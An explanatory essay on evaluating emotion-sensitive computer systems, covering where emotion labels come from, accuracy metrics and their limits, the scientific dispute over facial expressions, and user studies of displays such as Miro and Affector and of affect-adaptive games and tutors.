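# Evaluating emotion-sensitive computer systems with the people they affect: user studies, inclusive design and responsible AI

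## What emotion-sensitive systems do, and what an accuracy score leaves out

Affective computing is the part of computer science that deals with human emotion. It covers software that detects emotion, responds to it, imitates it or tries to change it. Examples include a camera system that looks for anger in a driver's face and a tutoring program that slows down when a pupil gets frustrated. The computer scientist Rosalind Picard named the field and, in the 1995 technical report *Affective Computing*, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". Picard later added "deliberately" before "influences", which excludes programs that affect emotions only by accident. Picard argued in a 1997 book, which Salah and El Ali call seminal in *Affective User Interfaces* (2025), that computers need emotional abilities "to function with intelligence and sensitivity toward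 humans".

Picard's early example was a computer piano teacher that would follow the pupil's timing and phrasing and also watch the pupil's face. It would give harder exercises to a pupil who played well and looked pleased, and would slow down and encourage one who made many mistakes and looked frustrated. Distress without any mistakes is harder to deal with, because Picard said it might come from a moving requiem, a stuck piano key or a need for more information. A program could therefore detect distress every time and still respond in the wrong way.

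Systems now use more kinds of input. Salah and El Ali list cameras, microphones, written text, posture, touch, heart rate, skin conductance and virtual-reality headsets. Face software used to struggle outside the laboratory, where light is poor and heads turn, but larger models trained on very large datasets now cope much better. Language models have also changed the field. Hegde and Jayalath (2025), in *Emotions in the Loop*, found that much recent research simply tests general-purpose chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, on emotion tasks. In one evaluation they review, Amin and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on thirteen such tasks. The models did very well on sentiment and toxic language, and less well on tasks where the signal was implicit, such as judging how engaged someone is. Both models are now several generations old, so these scores don't show how well current models perform.

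### From sensor to label to response

Driver monitoring is a good example of how the parts of an emotion-sensitive system work together. Driver monitoring systems use face analysis and eye tracking to detect drowsiness and distraction. Researchers have extended the monitoring to anger, because anger and high arousal are associated with aggressive and risky driving.

First, a camera films the driver. Software then finds landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the mouth, and estimates which action units are present. Action units are the visible facial movements listed in the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. FACS describes movements, such as a lowered brow (unit 4) or a pulled-up lip corner (unit 12), but not what the person feels.

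The next step is emotion recognition, the automatic assignment of an emotional state to a person. A model trained on earlier examples turns the movements into a label from a set the developer chose beforehand. Many developers choose a short list of categories, usually happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. Others place the driver on two scales, valence (how pleasant the state is) and arousal (how energetic). Both choices lose information. When Salah and El Ali plot English words on scales of this kind, "depressed" and "bored" land very close together, though a friend would respond to the two states differently.

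The system's last step is to respond. Researchers have tried calming music, soft ambient light and a sympathetic voice on angry drivers. Salah and El Ali warn that such measures may distract drivers or seem patronising, and they want careful tests under real conditions.

An accuracy score normally covers only the label, the middle of this chain. The label is based on what Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, call the common view, the belief that each emotion has its own facial configuration, so that a scowl indicates anger. Microsoft, which then sold a face-reading service called Emotion API, described its emotion categories as "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

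### Where the right answers come from

Developers need examples with the right answer attached, both to train the labelling step and later to grade it. They call these answers the ground truth, but the term overstates their certainty, because nobody can look up what a driver felt at a given moment. The answers mostly come from an actor, an observer or the person concerned.

When researchers film an actor who has been asked to look angry, they label the clip as anger, whatever the actor felt. Salah and El Ali note that datasets of emotional posture typically rely on actors, and that onlookers recognise acted emotion more easily, although it lacks the richness of real emotion. Testing on acted emotion therefore makes software look more accurate than it would be on real emotion. D'Mello and Kory's review of close to a hundred systems, which Salah and El Ali cite, found that combining signals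 such as face and voice improved results less on natural material than on acted material.

Other developers film people who are not acting and ask onlookers to name the emotion, which produces labels of observed emotion. A trained FACS coder needs 50 to 60 minutes to score one minute of video, so many projects pay crowdworkers instead. Because crowdworkers have little reason to spend long on a clip, these projects check how often the workers agree. This is a sensible guard against carelessness, but it cannot show that the labels are right, because people who share a stereotype will agree on it. The wording of the task also affects the labels. Barrett and colleagues describe how people who must choose from a few emotion words reliably match a scowl with anger, while people given other stories will match scowls with being "determined" or "puzzled".

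The remaining option is to ask people what they feel, and their answers are called reported affect. Researchers have many instruments for collecting it. The Positive and Negative Affect Schedule has people rate twenty feelings, ten pleasant and ten unpleasant, on a five-point scale. The Affect Grid needs only one mark on a nine-by-nine square. Self-reports also have faults, because memories of a feeling become less accurate with time and people hold back answers that clash with the image they want to project. Some people cannot put their feelings into words, a condition psychologists call alexithymia.

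Salah and El Ali rank objective measurements, such as physiological responses, as the most reliable ground truth, ahead of expert labels. Barrett and colleagues are far less hopeful about body signals. They report that skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same in anger, and that it also rises in many other states. The two positions are closer than they look, because Salah and El Ali mainly claim that signals like heart rate and sweat can track how worked up a person is. Someone still has to say whether the person is furious or thrilled.

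The sources of emotion labels disagree because they record different things. For example, a driver stuck in traffic might smile tightly. An actor asked to show happiness would produce the same smile, a crowdworker might label the driver calm, and the driver might report being furious. None of these labels is plainly correct. But when a company claims that its product can tell what people feel, self-reports deserve more weight than the other labels, because they come from the people the product will affect.

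### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Suppose a developer has settled on labels and wants software that detects distress in video clips. A true positive (TP) is a distressed clip that the system flags, and a false positive (FP) is a calm clip that it flags. A false negative (FN) is a distressed clip that it misses, and a true negative (TN) is a calm clip that it leaves alone. The usual scores follow from these counts:

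- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all clips. This is the share of clips that the system gets right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of flagged clips that really show distress.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of distressed clips that the system catches.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to the same as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). It is high only when precision and recall are both high.

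Suppose 20 of 100 clips show distress and the other 80 are calm. System A flags no clips. System B flags all 20 distressed clips and 20 of the calm ones.

| | Distressed clips flagged | Calm clips flagged | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| System B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |

The two systems have the same accuracy, even though A never flags anyone. B has a much higher F1 score, but whether it is better depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag brings a nurse, A leaves 20 distressed people without help, while B sends a nurse to 20 calm people who don't need one. If a flag goes to an employer, A harms nobody, while B puts 20 calm people under suspicion and exposes 20 distressed ones. None of the listed formulas includes the response to a flag, so none can settle which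 system is better.

The scores also depend on how common distress is. Suppose that only 20 clips in 1,000 show it, and that B still catches every distressed clip and wrongly flags a quarter of the calm ones. B now raises 20 correct alarms and 245 false ones, so its precision falls to about 8% and its accuracy to 75.5%. A, which still flags nothing, reaches 98% accuracy. A developer who tests on clips with plenty of emotion and then sells the product for ordinary life, where strong emotion is rarer, should expect similar changes in the scores.

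Real results show the same gap between scores. Barrett and colleagues report that in the 2017 EmotioNet Challenge, 38 algorithms trained on a million images were tested on detecting facial movements, called action units, in pictures from everyday conditions. Accuracy was below 83% and F1 below 0.65, compared with accuracy above 90% for images taken under ideal laboratory conditions. Newer software does better. But the challenge scores measured only agreement with human experts' coding of facial movements, and detecting movements is the easier part of the job.

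An accuracy score also depends on whose labels are used. Suppose that observers' labels differ from the people's own reports in 30 of the 100 clips. Scored against the observers' labels, a system that matches the observers perfectly gets 100% but agrees with the people in only 70 clips, while a system that matches the people perfectly gets only 70%. A buyer can learn little from a score between these two about how often the system agrees with the people. With two possible labels, distressed or calm, a system that scores 80% could agree with the people in as few as 50 clips or as many as 90, depending on whether its errors fall where the observers' labels match the people's reports or where they differ. Researchers who compare software output with workers' own reports face this problem.

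### The dispute over faces

The thirty clips are invented, but Barrett and colleagues give strong reasons to expect a similar gap wherever software infers emotion from faces. An app that registers a frown and reports sadness is inferring the cause from the movement, which they call a reverse inference. It needs the probability of sadness given a frown. Studies of how people move their faces usually measure the probability of a frown given sadness, which can be very different.

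Barrett and colleagues set four criteria that a facial configuration must meet before anyone may call it the expression of an emotion. It must be reliable, meaning that people experiencing the emotion make the predicted face much more often than chance. It must be specific, meaning that they do not also make it at other times, such as when they are confused, hungry or trying to influence somebody. It must generalize across studies, situations and peoples, including small and remote societies. It must also be valid, meaning that the person making the face is really in that emotional state, preferably as shown by evidence that does not depend on anybody's subjective report.

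The evidence that people reliably make the predicted facial expression when they feel an emotion is weak. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) covering 76 studies and 4,487 participants. On average, the predicted expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, and its intensity correlated with measures of the emotion at .31. Barrett and colleagues count 20% to 39% as weak support for reliability and 70% or more as strong support.

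Less is known about specificity, because most experimenters don't report how often the expression appears without the emotion. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 showed a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes and is reputed to be the sign of authentic happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

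In an invented example, an app reads every scowl as anger. Its user is angry in 100 of 1,000 moments and scowls in 22 of those. The user also scowls in 45 (5%) of the other 900 moments, because of concentration, sunlight or bad news. The app is right about one-third of the times it detects anger, and it misses 78 of the 100 angry moments.

As for generalizability, Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks call fear as a threat to attack. Among 27 Hadza people with minimal contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably matched that face to a story about fear. Validity has hardly been tested. To check whether scowls mean anger, a researcher must already know who is angry, and this ground truth comes from the researcher's own judgement, from onlookers or from self-report. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer "agreement" or "consensus" to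 "accuracy". In their view, the products on sale detect facial movements, and it is premature to infer from those movements what people feel.

Emotion researchers disagree about how reliably emotions occur with their predicted facial expressions. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) pooled the evidence and found an average co-occurrence of .13 in studies that coded the full expression with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS). A published comment, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), draws the opposite conclusion from the same analyses. It puts the association at up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and argues that the association would be larger if the review had included certain studies it left out, such as those that tracked the same people across different emotions.

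A second reply is to drop the six categories altogether. *Mapping the Passions* instead treats emotion as high-dimensional. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* applied this approach to 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, largely from North America, Europe and Japan. It compared faces with self-reports, the comparison that matters most here, and found that facial movement predicted at least 12 dimensions of what people said they experienced, "despite massive individual differences in experience". *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* found that 21 of 28 dimensions of expression had highly similar meanings across cultures. This shows how people read faces, but not whether they read them correctly.

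Both camps can be right about their numbers. An association can be large by the standards of social psychology and still be useless for judging one person at one moment, since a correlation of .31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Barrett and colleagues agree that faces carry information and that people do not move them at random, but they object to reading that information from the face alone. Using faces as one weak signal among others, over long periods or across many people, seems defensible. Salah and El Ali similarly recommend accumulating findings over longer periods. An angry-driver system that reacts to a single scowl is much harder to justify.

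The argument about faces does not apply to systems that analyse text or voice, but their labels still come from an actor, an annotator or the speaker, so the argument about labels applies to them too.

### What remains open after a perfect score

Even if the angry-driver system perfectly matched drivers' own reports, it might still be useless. The music might not calm anyone, and finding out would require comparing drives with and without it. Drivers might feel insulted when the car comments on their anger. They might also trust the system too much or too little, because perceived accuracy (how often users believe a system is right) can differ from measured accuracy.

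A test on clips also can't show how people's responses to a system change over time. Salah and El Ali observe that interactive art built on emotion sensing often loses people's attention once the novelty wears off, and there is no obvious reason why a dashboard should do better. After three months, drivers might ignore the system, or they might have stopped noticing their own anger because they rely on the car to detect it.

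An average accuracy score can also hide which groups the system gets wrong more often. If a system is right for 90% of one group of 80 people and 40% of another group of 20, its overall accuracy is 80%. Salah and El Ali advise buyers to check commercial face software for age, race and sex biases that come from the training conditions.

An accuracy score also doesn't show whether people consented. A data subject is a person whose emotions are analysed, whether or not they chose or use the system. In a car, that could include a passenger who never saw the settings menu. Even willing users can have doubts. Sharing a heart rate with a partner or close friend can help people understand each other, but it can also leave them uneasy about surveillance.

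Finally, perhaps nobody should build the system. An accuracy score doesn't help decide this, and high accuracy can be a reason not to build it. A system that let an insurer see every time a driver got angry would be more troubling if it were accurate.

### User studies, participatory design, inclusive design and responsible AI

A user study is research in which people use or judge a system while researchers record their behaviour, views or outcomes. Salah and El Ali mention one in which Terzioğlu and colleagues added a few simple behaviours to robot arms on a factory floor, including a movement that resembled breathing, and found that the workers' perception of the robots improved. The study involved no emotion labels, so there was no accuracy to score. How well such a finding applies elsewhere depends on the study's ecological validity, meaning how closely its conditions resemble real life.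 For example, a short laboratory session will not show what people think of a product after months of use.

In participatory design, or co-design, the people affected help decide what developers build and how. One difference from a user study is that they can join before anyone has decided to build, say, an anger detector. Drivers involved that early might ask for a system that detects tiredness but not anger. The value of participatory design depends largely on whom developers invite and whether they are free to act on unwelcome answers.

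Inclusive design starts from the different needs of people whom standard products serve poorly. A mood questionnaire is no use to someone who cannot fill it in. Johnson and colleagues developed ECHOS, a phone platform for the caregivers of autistic people who speak very little. Caregivers press a button for a state such as "frustrated" or "glee" when they see it, while a device worn by the autistic person records further data. This provides data on people whom ordinary datasets miss, but the labels still describe emotion as the caregiver observes it.

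Responsible AI refers to the principles, reviews, documents and standards that organisations use to try to prevent harm from AI systems. For an emotion product, it might mean testing a face-analysis tool for bias before buying it, recording who supplied the labels, listing uses the seller will refuse, and giving a reviewer the power to stop a release. An organisation can drop rules it wrote for itself, which is the main difference between responsible AI and law.

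## Miro and Affector: two office displays and two ideas of success

In the early 2000s, researchers at Cornell University built two displays to make office workers more aware of each other's moods. Miro turned survey answers into an animated abstract painting. Affector was a video window between two colleagues' offices. The designers judged Miro by whether viewers could read the office's mood correctly, and Affector by whether it helped two people think about how the other was feeling.

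### Miro

The designers projected Miro onto a wall in the shared space of a semi-open office of about 30 people. As Sengers, Kaye, Boehner and colleagues explain in *Culturally Embedded Computing* (2004), most of these people had nothing to do with the research group. The display was based on Joan Miró's painting *Blue*, with black spots and a swath of red on a changing background. For a week beforehand, participants kept journals of their emotions, which the designers used to set the display's normal behaviour. The display then changed in response to live input from a sound card, which estimated how active the office was, and from laptops around the building, which offered a survey that asked "How are you feeling?"

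The background moved toward yellow when people reported feeling happy and toward blue when they reported feeling sad. Fast dots stood for an energetic office and slow dots for a lethargic one. Miro used no emotion recognition because people reported their own feelings.

Boehner, DePaula and colleagues (2007), in *How emotion is made and measured*, checked whether Miro's colours and movements made intuitive sense to viewers and whether the display seemed to capture the right emotional climate. They concluded that it failed on both counts, though they give no error rate.

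But viewers often stopped in pairs or groups and tried to work the picture out together. One told another that the display was showing a lot of stress "because of all the NSF grant deadlines" (the National Science Foundation funds research in the United States). This misread the designers' mapping, and Miro had no data about deadlines. The listener still learned what a colleague thought was causing stress in the office. Boehner and colleagues count this as a step toward a shared understanding of the mood. It may have been, but two people can agree on a mistaken explanation, and nobody checked whether the office really was stressed.

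Most viewers wanted each change in Miro's picture to have one meaning, and kept asking the researchers for the "right" interpretation. Those who treated Miro as a tool were somewhat frustrated, while those who treated it as art were more comfortable. One participant liked that someone was asking about feelings, even if it was a computer. Some of Miro's effect may therefore have come from the survey rather than the painting.

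In 2004, Miro's designers wrote that they wanted to leave interpretation open, and that they would judge Miro by what people did with it and what meaning they found in it. The 2007 paper instead presents Miro as a failed attempt to transmit emotional information. The designers had wanted it to be both a source of information and a canvas for expression. An abstract painting is a poor way to convey survey averages, and a plain bar chart would probably have done much better, so Miro's failure is weak evidence that displays in general can't transmit information about mood.

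### Affector

Affector linked the adjoining private offices of two friends. Each office had a screen showing distorted live video from the other. The friends set rules that connected conditions in the room, such as the amount of light or movement, to effects such as inverted colours, coarse pixels or ghostly trails behind a moving person. They adjusted these rules over time.

The software contained no model of emotion. A rule might turn movement into trails, but none linked trails to stress. A friend who knew that the other had a paper due might see the trails as a sign of panic, and on another day as a sign of good spirits.

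Sengers, Boehner and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating affector*, call their method autobiographical design, in which the same people design, use and evaluate the system. Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers (2015) report in *Double Binds and Double Blinds* that the two users kept a diary of their emotions and their interactions with the window, while a third collaborator, the "external evaluator", prompted them to reflect and moderated their discussions. The team also counted interactions with the system, but used the counts to get the users talking about what had happened. By the designers' own account, Affector gradually became something that improved each user's sympathetic awareness of the other.

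This is encouraging but weak evidence. The users had built the window and presumably wanted it to work, and they could have learned a lot about each other's moods by knocking on the door. A comparison with some weeks without the window would have helped. The method does have ecological validity, since the two friends used the window in their own offices and could notice things that strangers would miss. But Boehner and colleagues say that Affector only works for people who already have a relationship, so we can't assume its success would carry over to others.

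The designers knew that critics might suspect them of an "anything goes" attitude. Khovanskaya and colleagues, who include one of Affector's designers, say that the team adapted familiar methods partly to show that an open-ended system could be evaluated rigorously. They also warn that such methods can pull an unusual project back toward the assumptions it was meant to challenge.

### Emotion as information and emotion as interaction

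Boehner and colleagues use Miro and Affector to distinguish two views of emotion. If emotion is information, a feeling is a definite state inside one person, which a system can detect and transmit, though possibly with errors. The system succeeds if the receiver ends up with the sender's emotion. If emotion is interaction, people partly work out what they feel by expressing it and seeing how others react. The system succeeds if people find it useful for interpreting, reflecting on and experiencing their emotions.

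Boehner and colleagues draw part of their case from anthropology. Catherine Lutz studied life on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll, where people speak of *song*, which she translates as "justifiable anger". Taking too much food at a communal meal may provoke it, and adults warn boisterous children that they might make others *song*. Software that labelled the feeling as anger would leave out that it responds to a broken rule and helps hold the community together. Boehner and colleagues argue that anger in Western countries depends on culture just as much. They accept that emotions have a bodily side, but don't think the body alone determines which emotion a person has.

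Two messaging tools show how this affects a design. Facial Affect in Instant Messaging (FAIM) sorted the writer's face into one of seven states, such as "confused", and sent the recipient a cartoon of that state. EmoteMail placed stark black-and-white photographs of the writer next to the paragraphs of an email, used colour to show how long each paragraph had taken, and left the recipient to interpret both. FAIM fails if the cartoon is wrong, whereas EmoteMail can't be wrong in that way because it makes no claim about the writer's feelings. But EmoteMail reveals more, since the recipient gets pictures of the writer's face. Affector has the same drawback, which may be hard to avoid in systems that don't label people's feelings.

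The two views also lead to different evaluations. Boehner and colleagues draw three contrasts:

| | Emotion as information | Emotion as interaction |
|---|---|---|
| What emotions are like | Delineable, with clear boundaries | Often ambiguous or mixed |
| Which evidence counts most | Objective measures, such as heart rate | People's subjective accounts |
| Who interprets the evidence | The evaluator | The evaluator and the user together |

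Checklists and rating grids turn vague feelings into definite answers that are easy to compare. But they can lead evaluators to prefer people and settings that produce clear emotions. Batliner and colleagues found that automated phone systems detected actors' frustration well but did poorly with real callers. An evaluator who expects ambiguity can still use a checklist to start a conversation in which someone might say that they are unhappy, but not in the usual way.

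Boehner and colleagues object to ranking objective body signals above subjective self-reports, because researchers use self-reports to validate the signals. To show that heart rate reveals whether an experience is pleasant, researchers show people emotional pictures, look for a pattern in their heart rate, and ask them how they felt. Once the pattern matches the answers, researchers use heart rate instead of self-reports, and cite the known faults of self-reports as a reason to prefer it.

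This argument is good but not decisive. People's sense of hot and cold helped establish the first thermometers, and we can now use thermometers to correct that sense. However, physicists have a theory of temperature that doesn't depend on sensations. Emotion researchers have nothing comparable, as the dispute over faces and body signals shows, so they have less reason to trust an instrument over a person.

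Two ways of evaluating computer games differ in who interprets the evidence. Mandryk and colleagues recorded players' heart rate, skin conductance and muscle activity, and matched them to profiles of states such as boredom and excitement. Researchers using this method generally don't show players the readings, in case seeing them changes the results, so the evaluator decides what they mean. Isbister and colleagues instead gave players small sculpted objects, some pointy and some bulbous, with no fixed meanings. Players picked them up during the game to express how they felt, and later discussed their choices with the evaluator. These personal accounts are much harder to compare across players than graphs of physiological readings, but the players had a say in what the objects meant.

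Boehner and colleagues think researchers should choose between the two views of emotion by their consequences, including who gets to decide what a person feels. They don't claim that either view is more correct.

### Höök's two-tiered model

Höök (2004), in *User-Centred Design and Evaluation of Affective Interfaces*, offers a two-tier model that covers both kinds of question. In the first tier, evaluators check whether users understand the emotions a system expresses and whether the system interprets theirs correctly. In the second, they check whether the whole system achieves its purpose, such as being fun or believable, and how much of that is due to its emotional part. This order helps evaluators find faults. If players dislike a game character, a designer who skipped the first check won't know whether they found the character dull or misread its expressions.

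One of Höök's examples is the Influencing Machine, an installation by Phoebe Sengers and others. Visitors entered a room with childlike scribbles projected on the wall and put postcards of emotionally evocative art into a wooden mailbox. A barcode on each card changed an internal model of 11 pairs of opposite emotions, such as happy and sad, and the model then changed the scribbles and sounds. The designers deliberately made these changes puzzling so that visitors would think about what emotion could have to do with a machine.

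This makes the first tier difficult to apply. A spiral had no correct reading, so evaluators could check only whether visitors realised that the cards affected the drawings and that emotion was involved. One group, a married couple and a friend, quarrelled about this. The husband was on the right track, but the wife dismissed all his suggestions and pointed out a computer under the table, apparently thinking that emotions could not influence a computer. Her understanding fails the first tier, but the group counts as a success in the second because the argument was the kind of reflection that the designers wanted. Some visitors, particularly older people and those less used to computers, felt intimidated, which counts against the machine.

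Understanding is therefore less important for an art installation than for a system that calls a nurse. Miro failed the first tier, and whether it passed the second depends on its purpose. It failed if it was meant to inform people about the office, but it did quite well if it was meant to start conversations. Evaluators should write down a system's purpose before they see the results. Otherwise they can excuse almost any failure by choosing a new purpose afterwards.

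It is also unclear how much Miro's emotional part contributed, because any strange moving picture might have made people stop and talk. A fair test would compare Miro with an animation that moved at random, and keep the survey in both cases.

Höök co-wrote *Experience as Interpretation* (2004) with Sengers, Boehner and colleagues, so she and the Cornell researchers are not rival camps. The paper argues that users construct their own experience of a system. It also admits that this makes it hard to see how designers can reliably produce a particular kind of experience.

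### Failure and comparison when users decide the meaning

A system can fail even when users are free to interpret it as they like. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Gaver, Bowers and colleagues (2009) describe one they built that did fail, the Home Health Monitor. It used sensors around a home, for example under sofa cushions, to score the household on qualities such as "busy" or "social". It then printed short comments, such as "work is a natural form of relaxation". The designers didn't expect the scores to be fully accurate. They thought that random comments and perfectly accurate ones would both be boring, and that something in between might lead people to reflect on their own lives.

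An earlier version, which printed horoscopes, had worked fairly well in a large London household. Its members often thought the output was wrong, and some suspected the sensors were fake, but they read the horoscopes regularly and often debated whether the advice was appropriate. A couple in a London apartment lived with the new version for three months, but it failed to engage them. The designers tried photographs and pie charts instead of comments, and finally judged the system a failure.

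Gaver and colleagues group the symptoms of failure under engagement, reference, accommodation, and surprise and insight. Roughly, a system shows signs of failing if people stop paying attention to it, don't connect it with anything else, find it awkward to live with or learn nothing from it. These are judgements, but other people can check them against what happened in the home, and the designers can't simply overrule a household that finds the system boring.

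The four themes also allow rough comparisons between systems, since Gaver and colleagues arrived at them by setting the failed monitor beside more successful designs. They would not show whether Affector is better than Miro, because Affector served two friends and Miro a whole office. Researchers could test that directly by giving the same pairs of colleagues each display for a few weeks, along with a random display and a period with none. Each evening, both people would write down how they had felt and how they thought the other had felt. The results would show which display brought the guesses closer to the other person's own account. Boehner and colleagues might object that the nightly questions force feelings into definite answers and become part of the experience, as Miro's survey did. That is a real drawback, but anyone who claims that one display improves mutual understanding more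 than another needs some evidence of this kind.

*Mirror Ritual* (Rajcic and McCormack, 2020), a later design, raises the same issue. It has a camera and a screen behind a two-way mirror. When someone looks into it, software sorts the person's face into one of seven categories, such as happiness or fear, and picks a matching word. A face classed as happy with 35% confidence gives "glad", while 95% gives "ecstatic". The word starts a short poem, written by a version of the language model GPT-2 that Rajcic and McCormack retrained on 2,605 short texts, mostly horoscopes and postmodern poetry. The poem appears on the glass and fades when the person turns away.

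A faint smile can be unmistakable, so confidence is a crude measure of intensity. Rajcic and McCormack don't need the label to be right, because they use it to get people thinking about their feelings. They argue that only the person concerned can judge whether a system has understood them. Participants used the mirror over a sustained period, and each developed a personal interpretation of its poems. This fits the aim of the design, but it doesn't show that reading faces helped. People might find just as much meaning in poems that start from a random word.

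### Systems that judge people

Leaving a display's meaning open works best when little depends on it. No harm is done if a colleague misreads Miro and starts talking about grant deadlines, but starting a conversation doesn't justify the display if a manager misreads it and takes work away from someone who seems stressed. Software that rates job applicants or flags angry employees leads to decisions about people who may never see its output. Error rates matter for such software, and vague output would make things worse because a manager could read almost anything into it. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use the standard they applied to Affector to excuse a system that judges people.

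When a system judges people, it matters more who decides what they feel. Boehner and colleagues point out that evaluators who treat emotion as information can end up treating the user's own claims as noise. An employee's statement that a label is wrong should count as evidence against the label.

Sellers can also decide which feelings are worth having. *Emotional Biosensing* (2018) criticises advertisements for wearable sensors, including one that invited people to "give the gift of calm" for Valentine's Day, because they promote one particular vision of the good life. Someone with a good reason to be angry, for example, may not want a device that treats anger as a problem. The office workers at Cornell could describe their feelings in their own answers or walk past the laptop without answering, but people whose employer reads their faces with a camera may not be able to do either.

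## An affective game and an emotion-aware tutor: does better recognition help the user?

Miro and Affector did not use emotion recognition, but a game or tutor that adapts to its user's mood depends on it. If a game gets easier whenever it detects frustration, its developer needs to know how accurate the detection must be before players enjoy the game more. A tutor's developer also needs to know whether pupils learn more.

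### Games with a preset accuracy

A real emotion recogniser works better for some people than for others, so it is hard to isolate the effect of accuracy. McCrea, Geršak and Novak (2017), in *Absolute and Relative User Perception of Classification Accuracy*, avoided this problem by faking the recogniser. They told eighty people that a video game would adjust its difficulty to their brain activity, but the sensor the players wore on their heads had no effect on the game.

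*Effects of adaptation accuracy and magnitude in affect-aware difficulty adaptation* (Novak, Hass and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which players said once a minute whether they wanted the game harder, easier or unchanged. The game did as they asked in a fixed share of cases (33%, 50%, 66.7%, 83.3% or 100%). That share counts as its accuracy, because developers of such games usually treat the player's own report as the ground truth. Each person played two seven-minute periods at different accuracies, believing they were comparing two algorithms. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study, because people think they are using a working system while someone else controls what it does.

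When accuracy was higher, players had more fun (r = 0.46) and were more satisfied with the difficulty changes (r = 0.56). Most noticed a difference in accuracy of 16.7 percentage points, or about one extra mistake in every six changes. This was the smallest gap in the experiment, so we don't know whether they would have noticed a smaller one. However, Novak, Hass and colleagues say that players who tried 83.3% and 100%, a gap of the same size, could not reliably tell which was which. McCrea and colleagues tentatively suggest that 70–80% is acceptable for a game of this kind, and that researchers who want to improve accuracy should aim for a gain of at least 10%.

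The experiment was partly meant to correct an earlier one. In *Linking Recognition Accuracy and User Experience in an Affective Feedback Loop*, Novak, Nagle and Riener (2014) had 261 people play Snake online, without sensors, at different simulated recognition accuracies. They concluded that players would accept the system only if it was right at least 80% of the time. Accuracy correlated with satisfaction at 0.43 but with fun at only 0.10. The weak correlation with fun may understate how much accuracy affects enjoyment, because about 40% of players dropped out, and more did so at low accuracies. People who disliked the game left, so the questionnaires came from those who minded its mistakes least.

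Geršak, McCrea and Novak (2016), in *Measuring the Effect of Classification Accuracy on User Experience*, therefore moved Snake into a laboratory, where only 3.5% of the data was lost. They attached a skin-conductance sensor to each of 110 players, pretended to calibrate it and left it switched off. The game then made six difficulty changes, of which two to six matched the player's wishes. Of the players who answered on a computer, this share would recommend the system for practical use:

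| Changes that matched the player's wishes | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would recommend it | 25% | 44% | 47% | 95% | 88% |

Geršak and colleagues put the minimum acceptable accuracy at about 80%, but nobody played at that level. Approval jumped between 66.7% and 83.3%, so the real threshold could be anywhere in that range. It could also be lower for a game that people enjoy more.

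Accuracy correlated with fun at 0.53 among the 25 people who rated fun on paper, but at only 0.21, which was not statistically significant, among those who used an on-screen slider. The slider started in the middle, and 10 of 80 people never moved it. The paper group was so small that the difference could be chance, but ratings from people who left the slider untouched could easily hide a real effect.

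These are old results from simple games, so 80% is not a suitable target for a current product. The experiments also probably overstate how well people notice mistakes in real emotion recognition. Players had just told the game what they wanted, so they could see the mistake when they asked the snake to slow down and it sped up. People whose car or phone silently infers their mood can't check the result so easily.

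Novak, Hass and colleagues later tried the method on a task closer to work, a multitasking exercise in which 112 students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed radio instructions. Each student did it three times, with accuracy starting between 50% and 80% and rising by 10 points each time. For every 10-point increase, students rated their competence 0.48 points higher and their effort 0.40 points higher, on scales from 2 to 14. Their enjoyment did not change, perhaps because the exercise is not very enjoyable at any difficulty.

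At the end, the students rated how much they liked the three supposed algorithms. Students who started at 50% and those who started at 80% gave similar ratings. Novak, Hass and colleagues conclude that people can often tell which of two systems is more accurate, but are poor at judging one system by itself. If this is right, a company that surveys users of a single product will learn little about that product's accuracy.

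A study with real sensors had a less encouraging result. Darzi, McCrea and Novak (2021), in *User Experience With Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Methods for an Affective Exergame*, had 50 students play a version of Pong by tilting an arm-tracking device. Ten chose the difficulty themselves. For the others, the game changed it at random or based on their score, their score and personality, or both of these plus seven body signals, such as heart rate and gaze. The version with all the data matched players' wishes best, but questionnaires on motivation and absorption in the game showed no significant difference between the five groups, including the random one.

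A study with ten people per group is likely to detect only very large differences, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so this result doesn't show that the sensors were useless. Across the four automatic methods, players whose game changed the ball speed more accurately reported more enjoyment (r = 0.38), but also more pressure (r = 0.43). Still, anyone who wants to put eight electrodes on a player's scalp should have to show that the player benefits. The ground truth in these games is what the player would have chosen, so a game can find it by asking. Asking interrupts play, but it is very easy and always accurate.

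### Perceived accuracy and its biases

In the preset games, the researchers knew exactly how accurate the system was, but Fairclough, Karran and Gilleade (2015), in *Classification Accuracy from the Perspective of the User*, studied a real recogniser, built to tag films and other media by how interesting a viewer found them. They analysed data from 14 people, who each watched 40 one-minute film trailers while sensors recorded their brain activity, heart rate and skin conductance. After each trailer, participants said whether it was interesting. A program then classified their interest as high or low from the signals, and the experimenter told them the result. The program had four successive versions, each trained on more of the person's earlier answers.

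Fairclough and colleagues compared F1 with perceived accuracy. F1 combines precision and recall, and they calculated it on data held back from training. Perceived accuracy was the share of trailers for which the program's live result matched the participant's answer. The correlations between the two, from the first version to the last, were 0.58, 0.37, 0.82 and 0.73, and all but the 0.37 were statistically significant. The two measures were usually within 10 points of each other, and perceived accuracy tended to be higher.

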